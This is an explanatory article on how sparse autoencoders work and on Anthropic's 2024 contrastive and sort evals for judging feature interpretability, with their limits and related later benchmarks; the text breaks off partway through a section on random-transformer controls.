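# Anthropic's interpretability evals for dictionary learning and the partial recovery of known concepts

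## Sparse autoencoders and the need for a test of interpretability

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to express the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Finding such a set is called dictionary learning, and each direction an SAE learns is called a feature. Features interest researchers because many appear to represent something a person can name, such as Arabic script, the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in computer code. In 2024, checking this across thousands or millions of features was an open problem. That August, Jack Lindsey, Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly of the AI company Anthropic proposed two automated tests in "Interpretability Evals for Dictionary Learning", a short research note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. In both tests, Claude, Anthropic's language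 model, predicts when a feature is active.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents a token as a long list of numbers called activations. In some layers, each number is the output of one unit, or neuron. Trying to understand such a layer by working out what each neuron responds to mostly fails, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

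The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in small artificial networks. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent many more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction and the directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks like faint activity in others. When features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, few are active together and there is little interference.

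Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the points of a pentagon. *Toy Models* leaves open how far these results apply to real networks, but the hypothesis has lasted. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still defines superposition as a model encoding far more features than its hidden states have dimensions.

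Bricken and colleagues tried to build models without superposition, but found that neurons could stay polysemantic anyway. They explain this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires on only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires on two indiscriminately, so training for prediction favors the polysemantic neuron. They gave up on redesigning the model and turned to decomposing the activations of an ordinary one. Some researchers still try to design models without superposition, but the SAE work discussed here decomposes activations.

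### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, takes the activations x, multiplies them by learned weights, adds a learned constant and sets every negative result to zero (an operation called ReLU). Its output f holds one number per feature, the strength with which that feature is active on the token, and most of these numbers are zero. The second layer, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, plus another constant, to give the reconstruction x̂:

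f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a coefficient λ times the L1 norm of the feature activations, which equals their sum because none is negative. λ sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to reconstruction accuracy.

An SAE for a layer of two neurons might have three features, each a direction of length 1: one along the first neuron, one along the second, and one between them at (0.6, 0.8). If the neurons' activations on some token are 3 and 4, the SAE can reproduce them exactly by using the first two features with strengths 3 and 4, for an L1 norm of 7, or the third feature alone with strength 5. With λ = 1 the losses are 7 and 5, so training favors the single feature. If the model uses that feature's direction for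 Korean text, the SAE has found something that neither neuron shows by itself.

The directions must have a fixed length, or the penalty must account for their length. Otherwise the SAE could lower its loss by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match, without reconstructing its input any better or using fewer directions.

The SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely had 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons. A few months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

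### Sparsity, shrinkage and the variants of 2024

Researchers usually report sparsity as L0, the average number of features active on a token. They train on L1 because L0 is a count and provides no useful gradient. Lowering L0 normally makes the reconstruction less accurate. In the April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), raising λ from 2 to 10 for SAEs on a four-layer model cut L0 from about 82 to about 9 but raised the normalised reconstruction error from 0.095 to 0.255. The natural way to compare a new kind of SAE with existing ones is therefore to plot error against L0 for each and see which has less error at the same L0.

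The L1 penalty also affects these curves by pushing feature strengths below their correct values, because it depends on how strong a feature is as well as whether it is present. In the example above, lowering the slanting feature's strength from 5 to 4.5 adds 0.25 to the squared error but takes 0.5 off the penalty, so the loss falls to 4.75. In this simple setting the shortfall is always λ/2, so weak features lose the largest share of their strength. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) shows a feature of true strength 1 coming out at one half. The effect is called shrinkage, or feature suppression, the term used in Wright and Sharkey's *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (2024).

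Several new designs in 2024 addressed this problem. Gated SAEs, from the same paper by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, use one calculation to decide which features are active and another to estimate their strengths, and apply the L1 penalty only to the first. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, applied TopK SAEs to language models. These keep the k strongest features on each token and set the rest to zero, so they need no sparsity penalty. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which give each feature a learned threshold, leave values above it unchanged, and penalise L0 directly using an approximate gradient.

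*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measures the bias by repeating a test devised by Gao and colleagues, which keeps the same features active and re-optimises only their strengths. Re-optimising closed 91% of the reconstruction gap for an SAE with an L1 penalty and raised the strengths by nearly a quarter on average, but it did not change the average strength for a TopK SAE.

All three designs improved the trade-off between L0 and reconstruction, but it was much less clear whether they made features easier to understand. A better trade-off does not guarantee more interpretable features. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an SAE with unlimited features, exactly one of them active on each token, could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving every possible activation its own direction. No SAE could achieve a better trade-off, but its features would amount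 to a list of the activations.

Anthropic had encountered a milder version of this problem in practice. In the February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Adam Jermyn and three colleagues reported on a tanh penalty, which levels off for strongly active features and so removes the incentive to shrink them. Their SAEs had better L0 and their reconstructions preserved more of the model's performance, often by a wide margin, but the features were much harder to interpret. The team traced this to features that fired very often, some on more than 10% of tokens, and could not correct it at the time.

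L0 is also an unreliable measure. Anthropic's April update mentions cases where training for twice as long with half as many features changed the error and the L1 norm by less than 1% but cut L0 by 30%. The teams that proposed the new SAE designs also tested interpretability and found little difference between designs. A small double-blind study with human raters could not establish whether gated features were more or less interpretable than ordinary ones, and *Jumping Ahead* found features from JumpReLU, TopK and gated SAEs about equally interpretable. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) later evaluated more than 200 SAEs and concluded that gains on proxy metrics do not reliably bring better practical performance.

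### How Anthropic judged features before August 2024

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to guide their work. They tried an information measure, reasoning that the best dictionary would give the most compact joint description of the autoencoder and the data, but it did not generally track either sparsity or how interpretable the features seemed. They instead used a combination of reading features by hand, checking how often features fired, measuring reconstruction error, and testing on toy models where they knew the right answer.

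For the published results, the team relied first on human judgment. Adam Jermyn, a member of the team, scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The intervals covered the whole range from weak to strong activation, because polysemantic neurons often look interpretable if one reads only the texts that activate them most. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not form any hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The gap is large, but all the scores came from one rater on the team, and hand scoring could never cover a dictionary of millions of features.

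Bricken and colleagues addressed the problem of scale with automated interpretability, following a method that Bills and colleagues had published earlier in 2023. They gave Claude examples of text on which a feature fired and had it write an explanation. Claude then used only that explanation to predict the feature's activation on 540 new tokens, and the score was the rank correlation between predicted and true activations. Features again scored significantly higher than neurons. In a second version, Claude predicted which next tokens a feature or neuron would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

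An explanation can get a high score of this kind even when it is too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature from the work of Bills and colleagues that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scored highly, though it also covers every other use of the word. Gao and colleagues expected this problem to get worse as dictionaries grew and features became more specific.

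*Scaling Monosemanticity* added a rubric for specificity. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, read passages on which a feature fired and rated how well the proposed description fitted them, from 0 (completely irrelevant) to 3 (cleanly identifies the activating text). Templeton and colleagues applied the rubric to about 1,000 activations for each of four features they had chosen for their simple interpretations. Strong activations matched the descriptions closely, and weak ones matched less well. Because these four features were hand-picked, the team also ran the explain-and-predict method on 100 randomly chosen features and 100 randomly chosen neurons. On average, the features were significantly more interpretable than the neurons.

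*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a response on an online forum, bases its criticism on the weak activations. It argues that, by Anthropic's own ratings, the median text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature is irrelevant to the bridge, and that the feature's name fits fewer than a tenth of its activations. Those figures come from reading a graph by eye. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that very weak activations probably mean little and that the strongest have the most effect on the model's behaviour. Both points can be true, and together they mean that a feature's score depends heavily on which activations the test samples.

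The rubric also did not measure whether a feature fires whenever its supposed concept is present. Templeton and colleagues said they had found this hard to measure rigorously because it is difficult to generate unbiased text about a concept.

There was still no agreed way to judge a dictionary as a whole. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they "lack a gold-standard method" for doing so, and used the training loss as a stand-in because low-loss dictionaries tended to have interpretable features. The forum response listed the same gap among its complaints. The training loss did not help with the new designs, because losses with different values of λ are not comparable and a TopK SAE has no penalty term. A companion piece to the August note describes the resulting concern that the new designs might reach a better L0 only because they optimise it more directly.

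### The August 2024 note and what it leaves out

The note by Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly, edited by Adly Templeton, was a first attempt to fill this gap. In the contrastive eval, Claude guesses which of two similar prompts activated a feature. In the sort eval, it guesses which of two features a given text activates. According to the introduction to the August issue, readers should treat its contents like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting rather than a mature paper. Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly caution that the evals "only measure a single notion of 'interpretability'", a concept they call nebulous, and that fully assessing an SAE's quality would probably take a range of tests.

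The contrastive eval uses about a hundred named concepts, including photosynthesis, sarcasm, anthrax and planned obsolescence, to generate pairs of test sentences. The score is the share of Claude's guesses that are right. Anthropic does not report a percentage of concepts recovered.

There are three separate questions about features: whether someone who has seen examples of a feature's activity can predict where else it will fire, whether a concept chosen beforehand has a matching feature, and whether a feature is useful for a task such as monitoring a model or changing its behaviour. A good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the others. For example, the activity of the Arabic-script feature in *Towards Monosemanticity* is easy to predict, because Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired, rising to 98% at high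 strengths. Yet in a random sample of text, it did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different feature fired there instead, so someone who wanted one feature for all Arabic text would not have found it.

A feature can also fail separately on usefulness. The forum response gives the example of shutting down an AI system whenever its "code error" feature fires too much, and argues that the feature also fires on many things that are not errors. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss real errors. The August evals test only whether a feature's activity is predictable. Templeton and colleagues had examined concept matching separately, by searching for features that matched London boroughs and other listed concepts.

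## How the contrastive eval and the sort eval work

Both evals are two-choice tests. Claude works directly from texts on which a feature is active, rather than first writing an explanation, as in the explain-and-predict method.

### The contrastive eval

Researchers can search for a feature that represents a concept by writing a contrastive pair, two prompts that differ only in whether they involve the concept. A feature active on just one of them should capture something about the difference. But the Anthropic team often saw features fire on only one prompt even though the features' interpretations fit both equally well. The August note gives the example of a "flower" feature that activates on a description of one kind of flower but not another. Either such a feature does not match the concept precisely, or researchers have named it too loosely. The contrastive eval measures how serious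 this problem is.

For each concept on the list, Claude first writes a pair of test sentences, one that involves the concept and one that does not but is otherwise as similar as possible in content, wording and structure. The concepts include scientific topics such as photosynthesis, matters of tone such as sarcasm, and features of code such as imbalanced parentheses. Some are easier to isolate than others. For imbalanced parentheses, the pair could differ by a single character, as in `print((x + 1)` and `print((x + 1))`. For photosynthesis, Claude might write "The leaves turned the sunlight into sugar" and "The leaves kept the sunlight off the path", which differ in more than photosynthesis.

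The next step is to run both sentences through the model and find the features that are active on only one of them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), a later Anthropic paper that used both evals, describes the selection this way.

Claude then makes a guess about each remaining feature. The prompt contains text fragments that activate the feature, with the most active tokens and their strengths, followed by the two sentences. It includes a warning that the surrounding text may matter as much as the token itself. The prompt does not include the concept used to produce the pair. Claude reasons step by step and must choose one sentence even if it is unsure.

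When a "flower" feature fires on a sentence about roses but not on a matching sentence about tulips, Claude's ability to pick the right sentence depends on the fragments it sees. If they show many kinds of flower, Claude has no basis for choosing and will be right about half the time. If they are all about roses, Claude can choose correctly, because only the label "flower" was wrong, and Claude never saw it. A feature therefore scores lower for being unpredictable but not for having a bad label.

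### The two contrastive scores

The simpler score is the share of Claude's answers that are right. Random guessing gives 50%, so the score overstates how often Claude can work out the answer. If Claude can work out the answer for a share k of the features and guesses at random on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/2. A score of 80% would then mean that it could work out the answer for 60% of the features.

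The second score gives more weight to strong activations. For each guess, the team takes the feature's activation on the sentence where it fired and divides it by the feature's highest activation anywhere in the SAE's training data. The resulting number, a, lies between 0 and 1 for an activation within the range seen in training, and makes features with different scales comparable. With c equal to 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one, the score is

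weighted accuracy = Σ a·c / Σ a

Suppose Claude makes three guesses. It is right about features with normalised activations of 0.9 and 0.5 and wrong about one with 0.1. The raw score is 2/3, or 67%. The weighted score is (0.9 + 0.5)/(0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 1.4/1.5, or 93%. If Claude had instead been wrong only about the feature with an activation of 0.9, the raw score would still be 67%, but the weighted score would be 0.6/1.5, or 40%.

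The weighted score suits researchers who think weak activations mean little. It also lets an SAE score well when its features are predictable only when they activate most strongly, which was the forum response's complaint about the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

### The sort eval

Anthropic designed the sort eval to address two questions. The first is whether features are monosemantic, that is, whether each has a single meaning. If so, the texts that activate a feature most strongly should help predict which other texts activate it. The second is whether anyone can tell the meanings of closely related features apart, since SAEs contain clusters of features that seem to represent similar concepts but fire in different contexts.

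Claude first reads the dataset examples that most strongly activate each of two features, again with the activation on individual tokens. It then reads another example that activates only one of the two and decides which feature it belongs to. The score is the share of correct answers, and chance is again 50%.

The difficulty depends largely on which features are paired. If one feature fires on Korean text and the other on basketball, Claude only needs to recognise the general topic. If both fire on coffee, one in descriptions of cafés and the other in descriptions of flavour, Claude has to use a handful of examples to work out how they differ.

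Random selection almost never produces a pair of the second kind. Templeton and colleagues found that one San Francisco feature in their SAE with 1 million features corresponded to two in the 4-million SAE and eleven in the 34-million SAE. If the first feature in a random pair from the largest SAE is one of those eleven, the chance that the second is one of the other ten is about 1 in 3.4 million. The version of the sort eval that Anthropic later used in August 2024 and in *Circuit Tracing* draws its pairs at random, so it provides little information about the related clusters that partly motivated its design.

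Random pairs are also a lenient test of monosemanticity. Ameisen and colleagues describe a feature that activates on the token "rhythm", Michael Jordan and several other unrelated things. If its strongest examples include both rhythm and Jordan, Claude can easily match a new text about Jordan to it rather than to a feature for Korean. Claude would have trouble only if the strongest examples showed rhythm alone. The eval can therefore catch meanings missing from a feature's strongest examples, but a feature can pass if those examples show several meanings.

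### Earlier tests with the same format

Researchers had used choice tests of this kind on people long before they applied them to SAEs. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) describes two. Chang and colleagues introduced the word-intrusion task in 2009. People saw a set of words that a statistical model had grouped into a topic, plus one that did not belong, and tried to find the intruder. Borowski and colleagues used the two-alternative forced-choice task in 2020 to study image-recognition networks. People saw two images and chose the one that strongly activated a given part of the network. Both groups of researchers took high accuracy as a sign that the model's internal groupings made sense to people.

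Paulo and Belrose adapted word intrusion to SAEs. Their evaluator reads five short texts, four of which activate a feature, and picks out the one that does not. They argue that a feature is interpretable if a person can tell the texts that activate it from those that do not, even if no one can put its meaning into a sentence. They also point out that a score based on a written explanation depends partly on how the explainer was prompted and what it saw. Anthropic's evals also avoid this problem.

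The two authors took the test themselves on 105 features from SAEs for a small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% of the time when the texts came from the features' strongest activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features correlated with theirs at 0.83, which supports using a language model as the judge. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller and weaker open model, was right only 27% of the time, and its scores agreed less with the human ones. A low score can therefore reflect the judge as well as the features. This applies equally to Anthropic's evals, which used Claude 3 Haiku as the judge in August 2024.

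### What a high contrastive score shows

A high contrastive score is hard for an SAE to achieve, because the two sentences share most of their content and often can't be told apart by general topic. But it does not show that the SAE has features for the concepts on the list.

In the photosynthesis example, a feature for sugar would fire only on the first sentence and a feature for footpaths only on the second. Both features would enter the test, and Claude would probably get both right, so an SAE with no photosynthesis feature could still get a perfect score on this pair. The named concepts serve to produce varied text, and the SAE's score doesn't drop when a concept has no matching feature.

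A feature can also pass by tracking wording. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. One feature was automatically described as "references to coffee", but it fired on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it while the model was completing a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote about a casket instead. Another feature, supposedly for exposure to hazards or influential experiences, also fired on "exposure" in a passage about photography.

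"The taste of coffee" is one of the concepts on Anthropic's list. If one sentence in the pair mentioned coffee and the other mentioned tea, the "coff" feature would fire only on the first, and Claude would easily predict this correctly. But the feature would not represent the taste of coffee, or even coffee.

Common features will generally influence the contrastive eval's score more than rare ones, because a feature enters the test only if it is active on exactly one of the two sentences. If the two sentences were unrelated, a feature that fires on a share p of sentences would meet this condition with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% for a feature that fires on a tenth of sentences and 0.2% for one that fires on a thousandth. Real pairs are similar, so the exact figures will differ. The sort eval does not have this bias when it draws features at random.

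### Features that stay silent

Both evals also start from cases where a feature has fired, so neither can detect when a feature fails to fire when it should. In Anthropic's July 2024 update, a month before the evals appeared, Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson distinguished specificity, the probability that a concept is present when the feature fires, from sensitivity, the probability that the feature fires when the concept is present.

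To measure sensitivity, Turner and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 text snippets for each of four concepts, scoring the concept's relevance from 0 to 10. They then checked whether the matching features from *Scaling Monosemanticity* fired anywhere in the most relevant snippets. The Golden Gate Bridge appeared too rarely to test. The features for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions mostly did not fire, even on text that was clearly about their concept. For example, the tourist-attraction feature did not fire on a passage about Angkor Wat. Other features fired on some of the missed text, which suggests that several features may together represent a broad concept, but these did not account for every clear instance.

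These results depend on the name people gave each feature. A feature called "brain sciences" might respond reliably to something narrower. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoided using names in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they collected 15 short texts on which it fired and had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, write ten similar texts without seeing any description of the feature. The feature's sensitivity was the share of new texts on which it fired.

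They applied this to an SAE with about 1 million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Most features did well. But of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated interpretability test, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. Across all tested features, the correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was only 0.24.

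Most of the generated texts' failures to activate a feature seem to be due to the features rather than to poor imitation. Human raters compared texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where each text came from. They judged 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

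The 82 features make up about 6% of the interpretable ones. The true share could be higher, because Tian and colleagues excluded features that fired fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens, as well as those that often stopped firing when the surrounding text was cut short. This left 2,061 of the 10,000 features they had sampled. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with 1 million. All seven SAE designs they tested showed this decline.

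The much worse results of July 2024 came from a different model and only three features, but the two studies also measured different things. A feature can respond reliably to text like its own examples and still miss most of the text that fits its name. Anthropic's evals would not reveal these misses, because the contrastive eval drops features that are inactive on both sentences, and the sort eval uses only texts that activated one of the two features.

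### What a high sort score shows

A high sort score on random pairs shows that a judge given a feature's strongest examples can tell its other examples from those of an unrelated feature. Recognising the broad topic is often enough for this. A judge that identified broad topics perfectly, but could make no finer distinctions, would score close to 100% on random pairs and 50% on pairs that share a topic.

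Ronge and colleagues studied a cluster of similar features, the kind that random pairs miss. The five features, from layer 18 of Llama 3.1, all had descriptions involving coffee, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". For each feature, they chose ten terms that fitted its description better than the others, such as "WiFi" for the café feature and "Pinot Noir" for the wine and coffee feature. They then measured how strongly all five features responded to each set. If the descriptions captured real differences, each feature should have responded more strongly to its own terms than to the other sets, or at least more strongly to its own terms than the other four features did. The matching feature had the highest total response in only two of the five sets. They concluded that they could not tell the features apart by their descriptions.

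The wine and coffee feature was especially misleading. It did not fire on "coffee" alone but did fire on "cup of poison" and "drank poison", apparently because it responded to phrases about drinking.

Ronge and colleagues tested short written descriptions, whereas in the sort eval Claude sees the examples themselves, which might reveal a pattern such as "cup of" that the description missed. They also used isolated terms, which put features that depend on context at a disadvantage, and they studied a single topic. Even so, the five features show why a score from random pairs cannot replace one from related pairs. Any of them would be easy to tell from a feature for Korean text, but that would not help a researcher choose which one to use to monitor or change what the model writes about coffee.

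## How the evals were checked and what they showed

The August 2024 issue that introduced the evals also contained their first application, Anthropic's "Interpretability Evals Case Study". In it, Adly Templeton and four colleagues used the evals to test whether the newer SAE designs have more interpretable features or only a better L0 for the same reconstruction error. They first had to decide which versions of the evals to trust.

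### Choosing the metrics

The team had already revised both evals, especially the prompts, and confirmed that they passed sanity checks. To choose among the many possible metrics this work produced, the team used standard SAEs that varied in number of features and amount of training, all for a medium-sized, non-frontier model. The usual SAE had about 260,000 features and trained on 400 million tokens.

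The team plotted each metric against evaluation loss, the sum of the reconstruction and sparsity losses measured after training. Earlier experiments had given them "a strong prior" that a lower loss means better features, so they looked for metrics that reliably improved as the loss fell. They kept the sort eval on random pairs, the raw contrastive score and the activation-weighted contrastive score. Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, made all the guesses.

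The three metrics followed roughly the same pattern, though an SAE trained on only 32 million tokens was often an outlier. It was a checkpoint from 8% of the way through the full training run, before the final cooldown, when the learning rate falls. The team thought it was probably unusual in many ways.

Picking from a large pool of metrics risks picking some that agree with the loss by chance. If a plot shows five SAEs, a meaningless metric has a 1 in 120 chance of ranking them exactly by loss. Among 30 independent metrics like this, the chance that at least one does so is about 22%. The agreement between the sort eval and the contrastive eval makes chance a less likely explanation, because Claude answers different questions about different texts in each. Agreement between the two contrastive scores is weaker evidence, since both use the same guesses.

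### Comparing the SAE variants

The team then tested six SAE variants, keeping the numbers of features and training tokens constant and changing the strength of the sparsity penalty. For each variant, this gave a curve of eval scores against reconstruction error. A variant counted as better if it scored higher at the same error. The team applied the main change from each outside paper to its own training settings, so the results apply to the design ideas, not to the SAEs that other groups published.

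The newer variants beat the standard SAE, which the team called its most important conclusion. The newer variants scored about the same as one another, and the team warned against giving much weight to the small differences, because the evals were probably not precise enough to distinguish between the variants. It suggested that ease of use, reliability at larger scales and ease of studying circuits (the chains of features through which a model produces an output) might matter more when choosing a variant.

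The difficulty of distinguishing SAEs by their scores is partly statistical. If Claude is right on 80% of 500 guesses, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. Two SAEs tested this way would have to differ by about 5 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With 5,000 guesses each, a difference of about 1.6 points would be enough. But more guesses would not help if random pairs are so easy that every good SAE scores close to 100%.

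In the case study, SAEs trained with the tanh penalty no longer showed the problem Anthropic had reported in February. They had about as many very frequent features as the other variants, and those features were about as interpretable. The team's best guess was that changes to its general training method had fixed the problem, but it had not tested which change was responsible. A new design may therefore perform poorly because of the training settings rather than the design itself.

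### The circularity objection

The method looks circular. Researchers wanted an interpretability test because they doubted that better optimisation scores meant better features, but they chose metrics that agreed with one of those scores. If a low loss does not indicate good features, these metrics may not either. Anthropic had acknowledged in April 2024 that lowering the loss was not its ultimate objective.

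The best reply is that the two steps made different comparisons. The validation step varied size and training within one architecture, where losses are comparable and the team had already seen better features accompany lower loss. The test compared different architectures at a fixed size and amount of training. The method did not guarantee that the new variants would win, because Claude could have found their features harder to predict, just as people had found the February tanh features harder to interpret.

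This answers the charge of strict circularity, but a metric that works within one architecture may still mislead when used to compare several. Some of the new designs remove weak activations, which can raise the raw contrastive score directly. If a standard SAE produces 60 strong activations, on which Claude is right 90% of the time, and 40 weak ones, on which it is right 60% of the time, the score is 78%. A variant that removed the weak activations and changed nothing else would score 90%, even though the remaining activations would be no easier to predict. Anyone who considers weak activations noise would call this a real improvement, but it is a different kind of improvement from the one the team used to validate the metric. Comparing SAEs at the same reconstruction error limits how much a variant can gain by discarding activity.

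The selection rule could also reject a good metric. For example, Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew. Larger SAEs normally have a lower loss, so Anthropic's rule would probably have rejected sensitivity, even though it measures something that the chosen evals cannot detect.

### Transcoders and neurons

Anthropic used both evals again in March 2025, in *Circuit Tracing*, this time on transcoders, a type of dictionary similar to an SAE. An SAE reproduces the activations it receives, while a transcoder uses the input to an MLP layer (one of the model's layers of neurons) to predict that layer's output as a sum of a few features.

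In a per-layer transcoder, each feature helps to predict the output of one MLP layer. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads the model's activity at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The prediction for layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′), summed over all layers ℓ′ ≤ ℓ

where a(ℓ′) holds the strengths of the features that read from layer ℓ′, and W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) holds the directions that those features add at layer ℓ. The sparsity penalty used to train the CLTs was a tanh penalty.

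Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Scores on both evals rose with size and reconstruction error fell, much as with SAEs. The larger CLTs also trained for longer, so size alone may not explain the improvement.

CLTs scored higher than per-layer transcoders, and both did substantially better than thresholded neurons, which are the model's own neurons with every activation below a cutoff set to zero. A higher cutoff made the neurons more interpretable but left out more of the layer's output. For a fair comparison of the circuits each method produced, the team chose the cutoff at which neurons scored about as well on the evals as the smallest dictionaries. The team said it still relied heavily on subjective judgment to assess interpretability.

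Neither eval tests whether a dictionary follows the model's computation. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoder showed a path through seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features at layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues note that the collapse makes the circuit easier to read but may hide steps the model takes.

More recent work shows that the advantage of transcoders over neurons depends partly on which activations the test samples. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) ran the sort eval on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. They treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate features and kept only the strongest on each token. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from the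 top of each activation range, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that some transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. In one public transcoder for the same layer, these made up about 9% of the features but 64% of feature activations. A sort eval that draws features at random would mostly test the other 91%, which account for only about a third of activations.

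Many of those other features may be accidents of training. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point. With about 256,000 features, 89% of the neuron-like features had a close match in the second transcoder, compared with about 3% of the rest. The sort eval doesn't measure this, because a feature can be easy to predict whether or not it would appear in a second training run.

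### CE-Bench and contrast without a judge

In *CE-Bench*, Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) tried to measure interpretability without a language-model judge, because they thought such judges introduce bias and make results harder to reproduce. They chose 1,000 well-known subjects from the database WikiData and had GPT-4.1 write five pairs of stories about each. The two stories in a pair differ in perspective, context or implication.

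For each pair, CE-Bench averages every feature's activation over each story, giving two lists of averages, V₁ and V₂. It then calculates two quantities, rescaling the differences before taking the maximum over all features:

contrastive score = max |V₁ − V₂|

independence score = max |(V₁ + V₂) − I_avg|

I_avg is the average of V₁ + V₂ over all 5,000 pairs. The contrastive score is high if some feature responds very differently to the two stories, and the independence score is high if some feature responds unusually to the subject. The final score is the sum of these two scores minus a weighted sparsity term.

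Gulko and colleagues compared CE-Bench's scores with the interpretability scores that 48 public SAEs had received in SAEBench. Without the sparsity term, the Spearman correlation was 0.55. They tried different weights for the term, and a weight of 0.25 gave the highest correlation, 0.71. With this weight, CE-Bench and SAEBench agreed on which of two SAEs was more interpretable 77% of the time, up from 70% without the sparsity term. The correlation would probably be lower for new SAEs, because they used the same 48 SAEs to choose the weight and to measure the agreement.

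SAEBench's interpretability score depends on a language-model judge. Its correlation with CE-Bench's score suggests that CE-Bench can be used as a rough substitute that takes less compute, but doesn't show that either score is correct.

A feature that fires on only one text in a pair for no clear reason, like the "flower" feature, could raise an SAE's CE-Bench score, even though Anthropic considered this behaviour a problem. CE-Bench gives higher scores for large differences, whether or not anyone could predict them. Using the maximum also favours SAEs with more features, because they have more chances of a large difference. Gulko and colleagues did find that wider SAEs scored higher.

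CE-Bench rated TopK SAEs and a design called p-anneal highest among six architectures. Anthropic's evals could not distinguish architectures this finely. The ranking is weak evidence that the top two designs' features are easier to understand, because the score directly includes sparsity, with a weight chosen to match SAEBench.

### Random transformers as a control

An interpretability score should be higher when a model has learned something for an SAE to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) by training SAEs on language models with random weights. They used open models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

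They compared each trained model with three random versions. One was the model before any training. In the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, in one case throughout the model and in the other everywhere except the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output. As a further control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

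For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations of 100 randomly chosen features. Heap and colleagues scored the explanations in two ways. In detection, the judge uses an explanation to decide which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, the judge sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens activate the feature. The scores are AUROC values, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

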